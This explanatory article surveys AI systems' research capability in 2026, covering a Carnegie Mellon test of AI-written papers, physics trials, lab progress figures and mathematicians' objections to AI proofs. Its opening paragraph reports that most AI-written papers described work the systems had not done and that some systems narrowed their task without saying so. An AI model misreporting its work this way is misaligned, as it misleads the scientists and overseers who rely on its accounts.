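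In a test at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2026, ten specialists from American national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and nine AI systems wrote a paper on each. According to Inc. Russia, none of the 135 papers met all the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for scientific integrity, usually because they described work that the system hadn't done. In 21 cases the system had narrowed the task without saying so. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21 papers that passed the integrity check, but it also judged the papers, including its own. Human scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

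### Choosing a topic

In one physics trial, a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude for ideas in high-energy physics, then let them choose a topic and write a paper together. The models had a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking its calculations, according to Sky News Arabia.

This shows that chatbots can choose a topic, which few people doubted. Showing that they chose a good one would take a judgement from physicists in the field or several years of later work. The time needed for checking also makes it hard to compensate for poor taste with quantity. If a draft takes five hours to write and three weeks to check, a model could produce about 100 drafts while people checked one, and a person or another model would have to decide which to read.

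Suvrat Raju, who coordinated the test of 50 physics calculations, thinks current models lack this "scientific taste". Evidence from one of the newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, is consistent with his view. In November 2026 Anthropic had teams of experts use it on demanding scientific tasks, including the design of viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. It also misjudged which technical details mattered.

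AI companies' own figures suggest rapid progress on shorter research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI still described people as central to the work. Anthropic went further in June, saying that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in its research, The Decoder reported.

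A small share of the decisions can include the most important ones. OpenAI's researchers made far fewer choices than their 10,000 agents during the Navier–Stokes search, but the researchers chose to concentrate on that problem.

### Whether a solved problem teaches anyone anything

Some mathematicians have a different complaint about the results of 2026. On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. James Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the aim had always been to gain the human understanding behind the answer as well as the answer itself. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI himself, thought the proof was correct but said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stood. It didn't distinguish the important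 parts from the routine ones, or explain how the ideas fit together.

In a lecture at Caltech on October 9, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore a landscape but are not the reason for the journey. He argued that failed attempts and partial progress can teach mathematicians more than the final solution, and that if AI reaches the solution too quickly, people may never explore the other routes. He called further blind optimisation of problem solving "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics", according to The Indian Express.

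One reply is that understanding can come later. Mathematicians soon shortened OpenAI's unit-distance proof and built on it, and Gómez-Serrano expected the Navier–Stokes proof to help the field after some serious rewriting. Human proofs can also take a long time to absorb, and few people ever mastered the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

This reply is weaker if proofs arrive faster than people can rewrite them, as they did in October, when OpenAI released hundreds at once. In September, the company had set up an advisory group of mathematicians, including Hairer, to help review and explain new results, but it said the group would not advise on how fast to pursue them.

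None of this shows that models can't do research mathematics. Tao warns about models solving open problems too quickly, so he assumes that they can solve them. His objection is about what mathematics is for and how people should use the tools. Somebody could agree with him and still expect models to prove most of the theorems of the next decade.

The objection does affect the question of capability if explaining a proof is part of a mathematician's job, as Maynard and Tao clearly think, because a model that writes a correct but unreadable paper has then done only part of the work. Mathematicians could test whether a model can also explain its proofs by having it explain one and seeing whether experts who read the explanation can use the method on a different problem.
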